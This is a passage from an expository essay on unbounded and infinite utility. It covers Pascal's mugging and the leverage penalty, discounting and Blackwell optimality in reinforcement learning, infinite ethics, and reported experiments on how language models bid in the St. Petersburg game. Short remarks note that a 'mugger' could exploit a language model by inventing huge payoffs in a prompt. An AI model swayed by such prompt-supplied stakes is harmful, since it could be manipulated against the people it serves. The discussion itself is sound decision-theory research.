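10⁻¹⁸ × 10^(10¹⁰⁰) = 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 18)

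The story's improbability reduces the exponent by only 18, and that exponent is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Saving everyone on Earth for certain would be worth about 10¹⁰ units, which is negligible by comparison.

Sixty bits is surely too few to describe the whole story, which has to include a second universe with enormous computers and a visitor from it who wants five dollars. Yudkowsky grants that this is far more complex than the English words suggest. But even a million bits would lower the exponent by only about 301,000. The table gives the description length at which an offer is worth just one life.

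| Lives offered | Description length that reduces the offer to one life |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 60 bits |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 bits |
| 10^(10¹⁰⁰) | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

The first two offers are harmless, since a story about visitors from another universe plausibly takes more than 332 bits. For the third to be harmless, its description would need vastly more bits than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰). The payoff therefore has to grow at least as fast as an exponential of an exponential to outgrow the penalty for complexity. Yudkowsky complains that the payoff is too small in the best-known retelling, Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which the mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite". That mugger offers a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness, and Yudkowsky would readily give a random stranger's claim to such powers a probability below one in a quintillion.

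He also regrets that people now use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes. High stakes don't make a probability low, and he thinks stakes limited by the size of the visible universe cause no special trouble for expected utility.

### How it differs from the wager and from divergence

Some standard replies to Pascal's wager fail when the payoff is finite. Hájek, for example, objects that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has the same infinite expected utility as wagering. If the mugger offers a finite payoff, such as a googolplex, tossing a coin halves the expected payoff, so paying him outright is better.

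Another reply is that the chance that paying kills the people cancels the chance that it saves them. Yudkowsky answers that finite quantities have to cancel exactly. If the chance that paying saves them is 10⁻¹⁸ and the chance that it kills them is smaller by one part in 10³⁰, the difference is 10⁻⁴⁸. Multiplying that by a googolplex of lives gives an expected gain of 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 48) lives from paying. The mugger's promise alone creates some difference, unless people who make such promises are exactly as likely to do the opposite as to keep them.

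The mugging is also a milder failure than a divergent expected utility, because it has a solution. Each option has a finite expected utility, and paying has the higher one, so the agent pays. A commenter in the forum thread *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that an agent whose expected utility diverges has no solution, not even an unpopular one.

But the answer is fragile, because an agent that considers every program up to some maximum length can change its choice when that maximum changes by one bit. Among the programs listed earlier, the step from 35 bits to 36 multiplied the weighted output by more than 10⁶³. If the best programs of those two lengths favour different actions, an agent that stops at 35 bits will act differently from one that stops at 36. A further bit could reverse the choice again. The hypotheses the agent considers most likely then have almost no influence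 on what it does.

An agent that considers only a short list of possibilities might never think of a googolplex of lives by itself, but another person can suggest it in one sentence. That person can also make the number far larger by typing one more arrow in Knuth's up-arrow notation. Yudkowsky worries that a philosopher might try the mugging on an AI as a joke. A human would laugh, but a program that multiplies probabilities by utilities will apply that calculation to the mugger's claim unless its designers have built in something else. The mugger doesn't need to claim magic powers, either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from the minute chance that an everyday act changes humanity's long-term future.

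### The leverage penalty

In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky considers giving less weight to hypotheses that need a lot of memory or running time, since simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people needs both. He calls this a hack. It would also push the agent towards believing that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing to simulate than real galaxies.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalising the agent's supposed position in the universe instead of the universe's size. Yudkowsky developed the idea in the 2013 post and called it a leverage penalty. It rests on a counting argument. Suppose that at most ten people share responsibility for any one event, and that at most ten events settle any one person's fate. The tens are arbitrary and allow for shared responsibility. Each person then has at most 100 deciders, so a universe of M people contains at most 100 × M pairs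 of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Somebody who decides the fate of N people is in N of these pairs, so there are at most 100 × M/N such deciders. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/N chance of being one, however large M is.

Leaving out the constant, the agent should divide the prior weight of any hypothesis by the number of people it would be able to affect. If the hypothesis takes K bits to describe, its weight falls from 1/2ᴷ to 1/(2ᴷ × N), and its term in the expected utility is

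N × 1/(2ᴷ × N) = 1/2ᴷ

The value of an offer no longer depends on N, so an offer to save a googolplex of people is worth no more than an equally complex offer to save one person. The 60-bit mugger's offer is worth about 10⁻¹⁸ of a life. The weights 1/2ᴷ of a universal prior add up to at most 1, so all such hypotheses together contribute at most one life, and the sum converges.

De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply here. N can be as large as a Busy Beaver number, so these weights have no computable floor.

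Both factors are necessary. With a weight of exactly 1/N and no complexity penalty, the offers to save N, N + 1, N + 2 people and so on would each be worth one expected life, and their sum would be infinite. The agent could also bargain down the price without losing expected value. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent refuses to pay five dollars for one expected life and instead offers the mugger a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people. The smaller claim is 500 times as probable, so the penny also buys one expected life.

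Under the penalty, people can still conclude that they matter a great deal. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for whether it does. The prior probability of being in that position is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and by his estimate human eyes supply about a million bits a second. Looking around the room is enough, because almost nobody except a human on Earth would have the experiences of a human on Earth.

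### Evidence that can never be enough

When N is a googolplex, the penalty has the strange consequence that no experience could convince the agent. Suppose the mugger answers a refusal by tearing open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The agent would still insist that he can't do what he says. Its prior for his claim was at most one in a googolplex, so it would need to see something a googolplex times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. No human experience is evidence that strong, because the chance that a malfunctioning brain produced the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky's generous limit for a century of sensory input is a ratio of 10^(10²⁶) to 1, which is far too small.

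His second example is more damaging, since nobody in it claims to have powers. A physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, so people alive today could affect that many lives. The agent therefore has to reject the equations, however strongly experiments support them.

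In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky replies that the agent's behaviour can respond to evidence even if its beliefs hardly move. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest. The probability of his claim rises by about that factor, from 1/(2ᴷ × N) to 10⁹/(2ᴷ × N), and paying him now saves 10⁹/2ᴷ lives in expectation. Yudkowsky leaves out the 2ᴷ in his example and gets a billion lives for five dollars. With a 60-bit story, including it gives only a billionth of a life, and the agent would need a second, equally impressive miracle to bring the expected number to about one. A person could still receive that much evidence. The agent pays once the evidence is strong enough, however many lives the mugger names.

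Yudkowsky finds this reply a bit too clever, and it leaves part of the problem in place. The agent hands over the money even though it is practically certain that this will do no good. If someone offered it a bet on whether the dark energy equations were true, with only money at stake, it would bet almost everything against them.

He would prefer an agent that sees the sky open and concludes that its prior was wrong. His mugger has a good answer to this. If some evidence E would make the agent at least 50% confident in a claim H, probability theory requires that

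P(H) ≥ ½ × P(E)

before the agent has seen anything. By the limit above, E can't be much less probable than one in 10^(10²⁶). The prior for H is then at least about half of that, and multiplying it by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an astronomical number. So the agent ought to pay now, without any miracle. A coherent agent that values lives without limit seems to be stuck here. Either no evidence it could ever receive would convince it, or the mere possibility of such evidence obliges it to pay.

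Yudkowsky proposes giving up coherence to avoid the problem. An agent with finite computing power can't work out everything its beliefs imply, so if it sees a run of evidence for something it had thought absurdly improbable, it has reason to suspect that its prior was wrong. Only evidence it has received counts, so imagining a miracle gives it no reason to revise its prior. Sensible people behave roughly this way, but nobody could program the proposal as a rule yet. Yudkowsky admits that it is underspecified, and describes the choice of prior for an AI as a "wide-open" problem.

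The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* accepts the stubbornness. It defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising justification for keeping one's wallet, but grants that an agent with such a prior may still take some long-shot gambles.

### Goods that nobody can count in persons

The counting argument works because deciders are rare when each decides for many people. A commenter in the *Tactics* thread instead has the mugger threaten to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. The penalty has no effect on this threat because only one person is affected, so N is 1.

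Yudkowsky's version can handle some cases like this because it lets the agent count events in a causal network instead of people. A single life of 3↑↑↑3 years contains an enormous number of moments, and only a tiny share of them can come before the decision that settles all the rest. The same counting would apply to more intense suffering if it always took proportionately more events, say in a larger brain. But counting doesn't help if a single moment can be bad without limit, because the badness can then grow without adding events. Nor does it help with the agent in the previous section whose utility was the number on a screen in cycle 1,000, since that agent looks at one screen once and the number can be anything.

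So the penalty makes expected utility converge only for agents whose utility is a sum over many separate items, each with a limit on its value. Utility that counts lives saved, the case most people have in mind, has this form, but not every unbounded utility function does.

### Refusing as a policy

Mowshowitz (2017), in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" that, in his view, distorts the agent's beliefs to fix its behaviour. He would refuse the mugger even if he thought the claim much more probable than one in a googolplex, because an agent known to pay would attract liars. He compares this to robbers carrying guns rather than bananas because people hand over their money when threatened with guns. He would pay once the mugger had made the sky open, since a swindler who could do that would have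 easier ways to get five dollars.

This is good advice for people, but it isn't clear that an agent with unbounded utility could follow it. As a commenter on the post objects, the harm from attracting liars occurs in this world. If the agent gives the mugger's story any ordinary small probability, a googolplex of lives outweighs every swindle that could happen here. Mowshowitz answers that the policy also affects other worlds, where agents who reason the same way face the same choice, so the stakes on his side are just as vast. He adds that the agents can't all be offered a googolplex of lives, and that before he meets a mugger, his probability for a genuine one is extremely low. Both points reintroduce something close to the leverage penalty.

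Two further repairs leave the prior alone. The agent can ignore probabilities below some threshold, or it can have a ceiling on its utility.

### Language models in the St. Petersburg game

All these arguments concern an agent that calculates expected utilities and acts on them. Language models now give advice and take actions, but nobody wrote a utility function into them, so researchers have to find out by experiment how they respond to extreme stakes.

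Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, offered the St. Petersburg game to 28 models, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers explained the rules in the prompt, with prizes in dollars, and asked for the most the model would pay to play, as a single number. Each model answered 10 times at temperature 0, where output varies least, and 30 times at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness. The researchers took the median of each model's answers.

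At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28 models bid a finite amount, with a median of 10 dollars. At temperature 0, 25 did, with a median of 20 dollars. The team had excluded models that couldn't calculate the infinite expectation, so ignorance of it doesn't explain these bids. When the prompt asked for the expected value before the bid, 23 models still bid a finite amount at each temperature.

The bids look human. To find out whether anything like human caution lay behind them, the team changed the game in four ways.

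The first variant stops after 20 tosses and pays 2²⁰ dollars if no head has appeared. Its expected value is 21 dollars, one for each toss and one for the final prize. Huang and colleagues classed 26 models at temperature 0.7, and 25 at temperature 0, as "computationally rational" in this variant. The label means a bid of exactly 21 dollars, but it also includes any infinite or impossible bids.

The shortened game is strictly worse than the full one, since it pays the same if a head comes within 20 tosses and less if it doesn't. Yet the typical bid rose from 10 or 20 dollars to 21, so many of the same models must have offered more for the worse game. Neither the diminishing value of money nor a ceiling on utility can explain that, because a model that preferred more money to less should have valued the full game at least as highly, whatever its utility function. A simpler explanation is that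 the models reported the expected value when it was a usable number, and otherwise gave a number that sounded reasonable.

In the repeated-play variant, the model has 10,000 dollars and can play 100 times at the same fee, so it can afford at most 100 dollars a game. The team classed 15 models at temperature 0 and 13 at temperature 0.7 as computationally rational, which here means bidding the full 100 dollars. When the team prompted the models for the expected value first, the count rose to 22 at both temperatures. The label "rational" is generous, because a player who bid 100 dollars a game would spend all 10,000 dollars with less than a 1 in 20 chance that any of the games paid 4,096 dollars or more.

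The third variant set the model's wealth at either 100 or 10,000 dollars. At both temperatures, 13 models made extreme bids, such as everything they had, and 10 changed their bids little or not at all with wealth. Only 5 raised their bids moderately, as people tend to do. The last variant gave the model a job as a sorter of agricultural products, a nurse or a manager of computer systems. Bids rose with income across the three jobs for 4 models at temperature 0 and 6 at temperature 0.7. The other models' bids were flat or in no consistent order.

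Telling the models to imagine being human helped a little. At temperature 0, the number of human-like results rose from 13 to 27 out of 112 (28 models on four variants), but 73 didn't change category.

The sizes of the bids are less reliable than the comparisons between games. The prompt gave "10, 20, 100" as example answers, and both medians are among those numbers. Most models answered with their reasoning mode switched off. The game is also famous, so the training data must include many discussions of what people would pay to play it. Huang and colleagues did not test people on the same prompts and relied on earlier research to define a human-like response. They also say that their experiments can't identify what inside the models produces these patterns.

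The game also doesn't test Pascal's mugging. Its probabilities are stated and fair, the money is imaginary, and nobody in the story profits from inventing a prize. A test of the mugging would have the model judge how probable a stranger's claim is, and would vary the size of the claim. A model that gave in once the number was large enough would have the weakness Yudkowsky described. A model that always refused might be following any of the repairs above, or might just recognise the story.

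### Whether the models have stable utilities

The problem of unbounded utility arises only for an agent whose choices fit some utility function. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) had five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, choose between three options with the same expected value. In one story, a coach could gain half a point for certain, one point with a 50% chance, or two points with a 25% chance. The models took the riskiest option 0.8% of the time when the score was tied, and 85.6% of the time when the team was 15 points behind and the options reduced further losses.

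The apparent reversal may not be a change in taste, because in a tied game with two minutes left, a certain half point could win the championship, so the safe choice makes sense. Payne's other stories are better evidence. In a border dispute, the models chose the middle level of risk in 74.8% of cases when the wording emphasized losses and in 32.5% when it emphasized gains. In a story about changing careers, emphasizing losses had the opposite effect and made the models more cautious. In a purely mathematical version, which Payne gave to two of the models, the wording effect disappeared. A single utility function over the stated payoffs wouldn't produce this pattern.

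Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that models also pick up preferences from the prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value and said that people preferred 11 units of the first to 12 of the second. The models then favoured the first currency too, although less strongly as the cost of choosing it rose. They also favoured a currency when the prompt said only that people chose 12 units of it over 11 of the other, which anyone would do if the two were worth the same.

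In another experiment, the models read research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Models that read about a strong effect showed more loss aversion in their own choices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt limited their answers to the information provided. The currency experiments did not include this instruction.

Newer models have replaced most of those tested in the last two studies and may have steadier preferences. But if a model takes its preferences partly from the prompt, a mugger has an easier task than in Yudkowsky's scenario, because he can invent the payoff and also describe how much other people care about it.

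## Sums over endless time and infinite worlds

An agent's total reward can be infinite even when its future is certain. Rewards of 1 per step and 2 per step both add up to +∞ if they continue forever, even though the totals after T steps are T and 2T and the gap between them keeps growing. This matters in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat an infinite total as a limit that does not exist, so a policy with an infinite total can't rank above or below any other.

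This can happen even if the agent is not immortal. Ord considers someone who is sure the future will end, with the same risk each year, but is unsure how low that risk is. If the risk is h per year, the future lasts about 1/h years on average. If every h between 0 and some upper limit is equally likely, the average of 1/h is infinite, because the very low risks contribute without limit. A reward of 1 per year then has an infinite expected total.

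### Discounting

The usual remedy is a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1. The agent counts its first reward in full, multiplies the next by g, the one after that by g², and so on. A constant reward of r per step is then worth

r + gr + g²r + … = r/(1 − g)

With a discount factor of g = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step is worth 100 in total and a reward of 2 per step is worth 200, so the better stream ranks higher. If no reward exceeds some limit R, no policy is worth more than R/(1 − g).

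Some problems come with a discount factor. If the agent's life has a 1 − g chance of ending at each step, its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. An interest rate can also supply a value for g. Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount artificial when the problem has no such feature and the designer adds g for convenience, for instance to keep the sum finite.

An artificial discount can decide what the agent does. Suppose the agent can receive 1 per step from now on (the steady plan) or nothing for 100 steps and then 2 per step (the waiting plan). With a discount factor of g, the steady plan is worth 1/(1 − g) and the waiting plan is worth 2g¹⁰⁰/(1 − g). The waiting plan is worth more if 2g¹⁰⁰ is greater than 1, which requires g to be above about 0.9931.

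| g | Steady plan | Waiting plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 73 |
| 0.9931 | 145 | 145 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 242 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,810 |

Without discounting, the waiting plan's running total catches up with the steady plan's at step 200 and is ahead at every later step. An agent with g = 0.99 still chooses the steady plan. The designer cannot determine from the problem whether g should be 0.99 or 0.995.

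### The pole at g = 1

One way to avoid this arbitrary choice is to ask what happens as g approaches 1. The answer is clearest in a finite Markov decision process, a problem with finitely many states and actions in which the current state and the action determine the average reward and the chances of each next state. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that the discounted value of a fixed policy in such a problem has the form

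value = a/(1 − g) + b + e(g)

Here a is the policy's long-run average reward per step, b is a finite number called the bias, and e(g) is a remainder that shrinks to zero as g approaches 1. The first term has a pole at g = 1, the same kind of singularity that 1/x has at x = 0, and this makes the undiscounted total infinite. The totals 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … have poles of different sizes, 1/(1 − g) and 2/(1 − g), but the agent loses that difference if it sets g to 1 before comparing them.

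The bias measures how much more or less the agent collects, in all, than it would have collected by earning its long-run average from the start. The steady plan has an average of 1 and a bias of 0. For the waiting plan, writing g as 1 − (1 − g) and expanding the hundredth power gives

2g¹⁰⁰/(1 − g) = 2/(1 − g) − 200 + 9,900(1 − g) − …

so its average is 2 and its bias is −200, for the 100 steps on which it misses 2 units. At g = 0.999 the three terms shown add up to 2,000 − 200 + 9.9, very close to the true value. At g = 0.99 the first two terms are 200 and −200. They cancel, and the plan's whole value of 73 comes from the remainder. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same decomposition, with the average reward scaled up by 1/0.01 = 100, to build a learning method that handles the average and the bias separately.

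When g is close enough to 1, the plan with the higher average ranks higher, whatever the biases are. If the averages tie, the agent compares the biases, and if those tie too, it has to compare the remainders.

Comparing policies by average reward alone is simple but crude. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that average reward ignores anything an agent gains in finite time. Wasting the first million steps doesn't change a policy's average. If a task ends and the agent receives nothing afterward, every policy has an average of 0, including policies that fail at the task. Bias distinguishes the policies in both of these cases, but not in others. For example, receiving 2 units now has an average of 0 and a bias of 2, and so does receiving 1 now and 1 at the next step. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + g, so only the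 remainder shows that the first option gives its full reward sooner.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every g above some threshold below 1. This settles all the ties that matter near g = 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain why such a policy always exists in a finite problem. For a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a system of linear equations with g in the coefficients, so each value is a ratio of polynomials in g. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many points. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so beyond some point below 1 no two of them change rank, and the policy that is best there stays best as g approaches 1.

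*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that, by the same reasoning, the range of g splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. For the choice between the steady and waiting plans, there are two segments, which meet at g = 0.9931.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to training models to reason. Discounting encourages short reasoning, but too much of it favours speed over accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 unit, and a model can be right 90% of the time after 1,000 steps or 80% of the time after 100. With a discount factor of g = 0.999 per step, these methods are worth 0.33 and 0.72, so training favours the less accurate one. With g = 0.9999 they are worth 0.81 and 0.79, so it favours the more accurate one. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate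 available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest reasoning.

### How close to 1 is close enough

A designer can know that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews what mathematicians know about its location. In some problems with n states and random transitions, 1/(1 − g) has to be on the order of 2 to the power n/3, which is about a billion for 90 states. The running time of standard algorithms grows with 1/(1 − g), so a value this large slows them seriously. On a real computer, a g very close to 1 also makes the pole so large that rounding can erase the smaller terms. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that an agent with g too close to 1 may compare only averages and biases.

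An agent can instead compare the terms of the expansion directly. Arthur Veinott showed in 1969 that about n terms are always enough for a problem with n states.

All of this assumes that the agent knows the rewards exactly. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes a problem with one unknown number, θ. One policy averages 2 per step, and another averages 2 + θ. If θ is above zero, even by a trillionth, the second policy is better. If θ is exactly zero, the averages tie, and the first policy wins on bias. No amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly zero. The paper's learning algorithm treats near-ties as ties and reduces the tolerance as data accumulate, so its chance of recommending a wrong policy shrinks to zero. But it can never certify its answer when θ is zero. The paper proves that an algorithm can stop with a certificate only if exactly one policy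 satisfies the standard optimality equations for average reward and bias. The expansion near g = 1 therefore defines the best policy well but is less reliable for finding it when the rewards are unknown.

### Weights for agents in any environment

General agents such as AIXI may face environments with infinitely many states, where the expansion need not hold. Even the average reward can fail to exist. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives the example of a reward stream with one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, whose running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Hutter proves that if the long-run average and the discounted value of the remaining future both converge as the agent ages, their limits are equal, but either can converge without the other.

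Designers of such agents therefore keep discounting, but allow weights other than powers of g. They give the reward at step k a weight w(k) and require only that the weights are nonnegative and have a finite total. Wyeth and Hutter define AIXI's standard value this way. If rewards are bounded, the weighted sum is finite in every environment.

The choice of weights determines how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter measures this by the effective horizon, the number of steps over which the agent uses up half of its remaining weight. With g = 0.95, the effective horizon is about 14 steps at any age. With g at the crossover value of 0.9931, it is 100 steps. The earlier tie occurs because the waiting plan gives twice the reward, but only on the half of the weight that lies beyond step 100.

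A fixed horizon is a handicap for a general agent, since some tasks need a longer one. Hutter notes that for any g below 1, an ideal Bayesian agent choosing between slot machines can settle on the worse machine for good, because finding out more isn't worth the short-term loss. He suggests weights such as

w(k) = 1/(k(k + 1))

The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, so the effective horizon at step k is k more steps. An agent with these weights therefore becomes more patient over time. If it chooses between the steady and waiting plans at step k, the waiting plan is worth 2k/(k + 100) times as much as the steady plan. The agent therefore prefers the steady plan before step 100 and the waiting plan afterwards.

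The agent at step 1 already approves of both choices, so it hasn't changed its mind. An agent is inconsistent over time if it makes a plan and later, having learned nothing new, prefers a different one. For example, many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days, but would take 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment only if the weights it uses later are a rescaled copy of its original ones. The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) meet this condition if k always counts from the agent's first step, but not if the agent restarts the count at each step, so that the weight depends only on the delay. Among weights that depend only on the delay, only powers of g are consistent.

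Because of this failure, an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead may put off collecting a reward for ever. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in the weights, cause only small losses.

No weights with a finite total let the agent care equally about all times, since infinitely many equal positive weights have an infinite total. If the total is finite, then for any share of it, however small, there is a step after which the entire future has less than that share. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), everything from step one million onwards has a millionth of the total weight. With g = 0.99, its share is about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. In both cases, the agent would not accept a small loss now to prevent some disasters after that step, even if they last for ever. This may be acceptable to a designer who only needs the sum to converge, but it is harder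 to accept in ethics, where the later rewards may be other people's lives.

### Infinite worlds

Adding up value over the people or places in an infinite universe raises the same problem as adding it up over endless steps. Ord notes that some mainstream cosmological theories suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets.

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) calls a world "canonically infinite" if, for some fixed ε > 0, it contains infinitely many things (such as people, experiences or whole civilisations) worth at least ε and infinitely many worth −ε or less. Without the fixed ε, the values could shrink like ½, ¼, ⅛ and have a finite sum. The good in such a world adds up to +∞ and the bad to −∞. A person can do only a finite amount of good or harm, and adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite total unchanged, so no act changes either total. *Infinities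 In Ethics*, by steven0461, gives the example that there will be infinitely many whales whether or not anyone saves the whales.

Philosophers call this infinitarian paralysis. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* argues that a theory that tells people to maximise total value then either gives no verdict or permits every act. Doubting that the universe is infinite doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason that doubting the St. Petersburg offer didn't help the walker with the umbrella.

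The paralysis comes partly from using a number line with only two infinite points. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes that line as the worst case for reasoning about consequences, because no finite difference can register on it. A finer comparison would go person by person, as the comparison between the Petrograd and St. Petersburg games went toss by toss. But people, unlike tosses or steps, don't come in a fixed order.

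Suppose infinitely many people have lives worth +1 and infinitely many have lives worth −1. If we count two happy people for every unhappy one, we add 1 for every three people, so the total goes to +∞. If we count two unhappy people for every happy one, the total goes to −∞. Both counts include each person exactly once. If we alternate between happy and unhappy people, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which never settle. Many proposals for extending utilitarianism to infinite worlds take the order from space or time, according to *Infinite utility* (2021). The results of these proposals then depend on where and when people live.

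### Impartiality against improvement

The natural requirement that the order make no difference at all conflicts with the Pareto principle, which seems just as hard to give up. Under the first, an impartial judge should rank two worlds equally if they contain the same pattern of good and bad lives, even if different people live them. Under the Pareto principle, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement.

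Suppose infinitely many people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and everyone with an even number has a life worth 1 while everyone with an odd number has a life worth 0. If person 1's life improves from 0 to 1, the Pareto principle implies that the world is better. But the world still has infinitely many lives worth 1 and infinitely many worth 0, so we could have produced the same pattern by shuffling the original lives among the people. Full impartiality therefore implies that the world is no better, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

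Most theories keep the Pareto principle and require impartiality only when finitely many people trade places. Ord reports that even with this weaker requirement, any ranking of infinite streams that satisfies both conditions either leaves some pairs unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, in which case nobody can write down a complete rule. The two conditions also make delay matter. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3 and so on by one step gives 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is 1 unit less at every step, so the Pareto principle ranks the delayed stream as worse.

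The principle must also specify whether it applies to people or to moments. *Infinite utility* recounts James Cain's 1995 demonstration that these two versions can conflict. In one world, infinitely many immortal people start in misery, and each day one more of them moves permanently to bliss. Every person is miserable for a finite time and then happy forever, but on any given day infinitely many people are miserable and only finitely many are happy. In the reverse world, everyone starts in bliss, and each day one more person moves permanently to misery. The first world is better than the second for every person but worse on every day.

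Here it seems right to compare the worlds person by person rather than day by day, since people are the ones who suffer. But this gives up the natural order of days and requires matching the people in one world with those in the other, which is difficult when an act changes who is born.

### Expanding regions and other replies

The most popular replies bring back an order in a controlled way. For streams in time, the overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if its running total is higher from some step onwards. This ranks 2 per step above 1 per step, and the waiting plan above the steady plan. For worlds, one can add up the value inside a growing sphere and rank one world above another if its total is higher in every large enough sphere. If someone saves five lives, every sphere large enough to contain them has five more lives, so the world ranks higher than it would have without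 the act.

In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) find many such extensions promising. They argue that if we can affect, or predictably affect, only a finite part of the universe, many of these theories let us reason as if that part were all that existed. This would almost completely restore ordinary decision-making, so the paralysis looks more like a defect of the standard sum than a reason to stop adding up value.

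The difficulties begin with worlds that differ in infinitely many places. Suppose a line of planets is worth +1 each to the right of some point and −1 each to the left. A region growing outwards from that point always totals 0. If it starts ten planets to the right, its total settles at +20, and if it starts ten planets to the left, at −20. So this world is better than, equal to or worse than an empty one depending on where the count starts. Space has no privileged centre, and Ord notes that relativity adds further problems. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so they disagree about what a region contains at one moment. Ord's proposal, which gives sums infinite hyperreal values, also needs a starting point.

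A theory can leave two worlds unranked unless every starting point gives the same ranking. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) mentions a condition like this for a theory that values average welfare. In an infinite world, a finite act doesn't change the overall average, but it raises or lowers the average within any large region. Adding a person raises that regional average if the person's welfare is above the average of the background population. The theory can therefore rank finite acts by how far they raise people above the background average. This works only if the background average converges to the same number from every starting point, which isn't guaranteed.

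Another reply is to count only what the agent can cause. Nothing can travel faster than light, and current cosmology suggests that the part of the universe a person can still influence contains finitely many lives, so the sum over that part is finite. But an agent can't be certain that current cosmology is right, and if it gives any nonzero probability to a theory on which its acts affect infinitely many lives, infinite values can enter its expected utility again.

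Discounting by distance would make the sum finite, as discounting by time does for streams. In an evenly populated three-dimensional universe, the number of people at distance r grows in proportion to r², so the weights have to fall faster than 1/r³ for the total to converge. The method respects the Pareto principle, since helping anyone anywhere raises the weighted sum. But it abandons impartiality, because the same suffering matters less if it happens further away, even when help would be equally effective. Someone also has to choose the point from which distance is measured, unless it moves with the agent. In that case, travel changes the agent's values, much as weights that depend only on the delay can change its plans over time.

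Discounting lives by time also changes decisions that involve no infinities. At 1% a year, a life in 1,000 years counts for about 1/23,000 of a life today. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe that exponential discounting gives much less support to the view that the far future should guide what we do now. Ord objects to adopting such a discount merely to avoid infinite sums, because it changes the ranking of finite outcomes that the ordinary total could already compare.

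## Decisions with no best option

Without discounting, an agent can have no best option even when every option has a finite value. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent can either wait or act at each step. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and it receives nothing at any other step. Acting at step 2 gives 0.5, and acting at step 10 gives 0.9. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 adds 1/(t(t + 1)) to the reward, so acting one step later is always better. But if the agent follows this reasoning at every step, it never acts and gets 0.

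Policies can earn rewards arbitrarily close to 1, but none earns 1. The supremum of these rewards, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, is 1. A supremum is a maximum only if some option attains it, so these rewards have no maximum. A ceiling on utility stops expected utilities from diverging, but it doesn't guarantee a best option, since all the utilities here already lie between 0 and 1.

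### When a best policy must exist

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring a continuous utility function. Roughly, this means that events affect utility less and less the further off they are. More exactly, for any infinite history, the range of utilities among all histories that share its first n steps must shrink to that history's own utility as n grows.

The example breaks this condition only at the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has utility 0. However long the agent has waited, it can still act later and get a utility as close to 1 as we like, so the range of possible utilities, from 0 to 1, never narrows. In every other history, the agent acts at some step, which fixes the utility.

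If the agent has finitely many actions and percepts at each step, continuity guarantees an optimal policy. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. There are only finitely many ways to behave at step 1, so infinitely many of these policies behave the same way there. Infinitely many of those also agree at step 2, and so on. Together, these shared choices define a limit policy.
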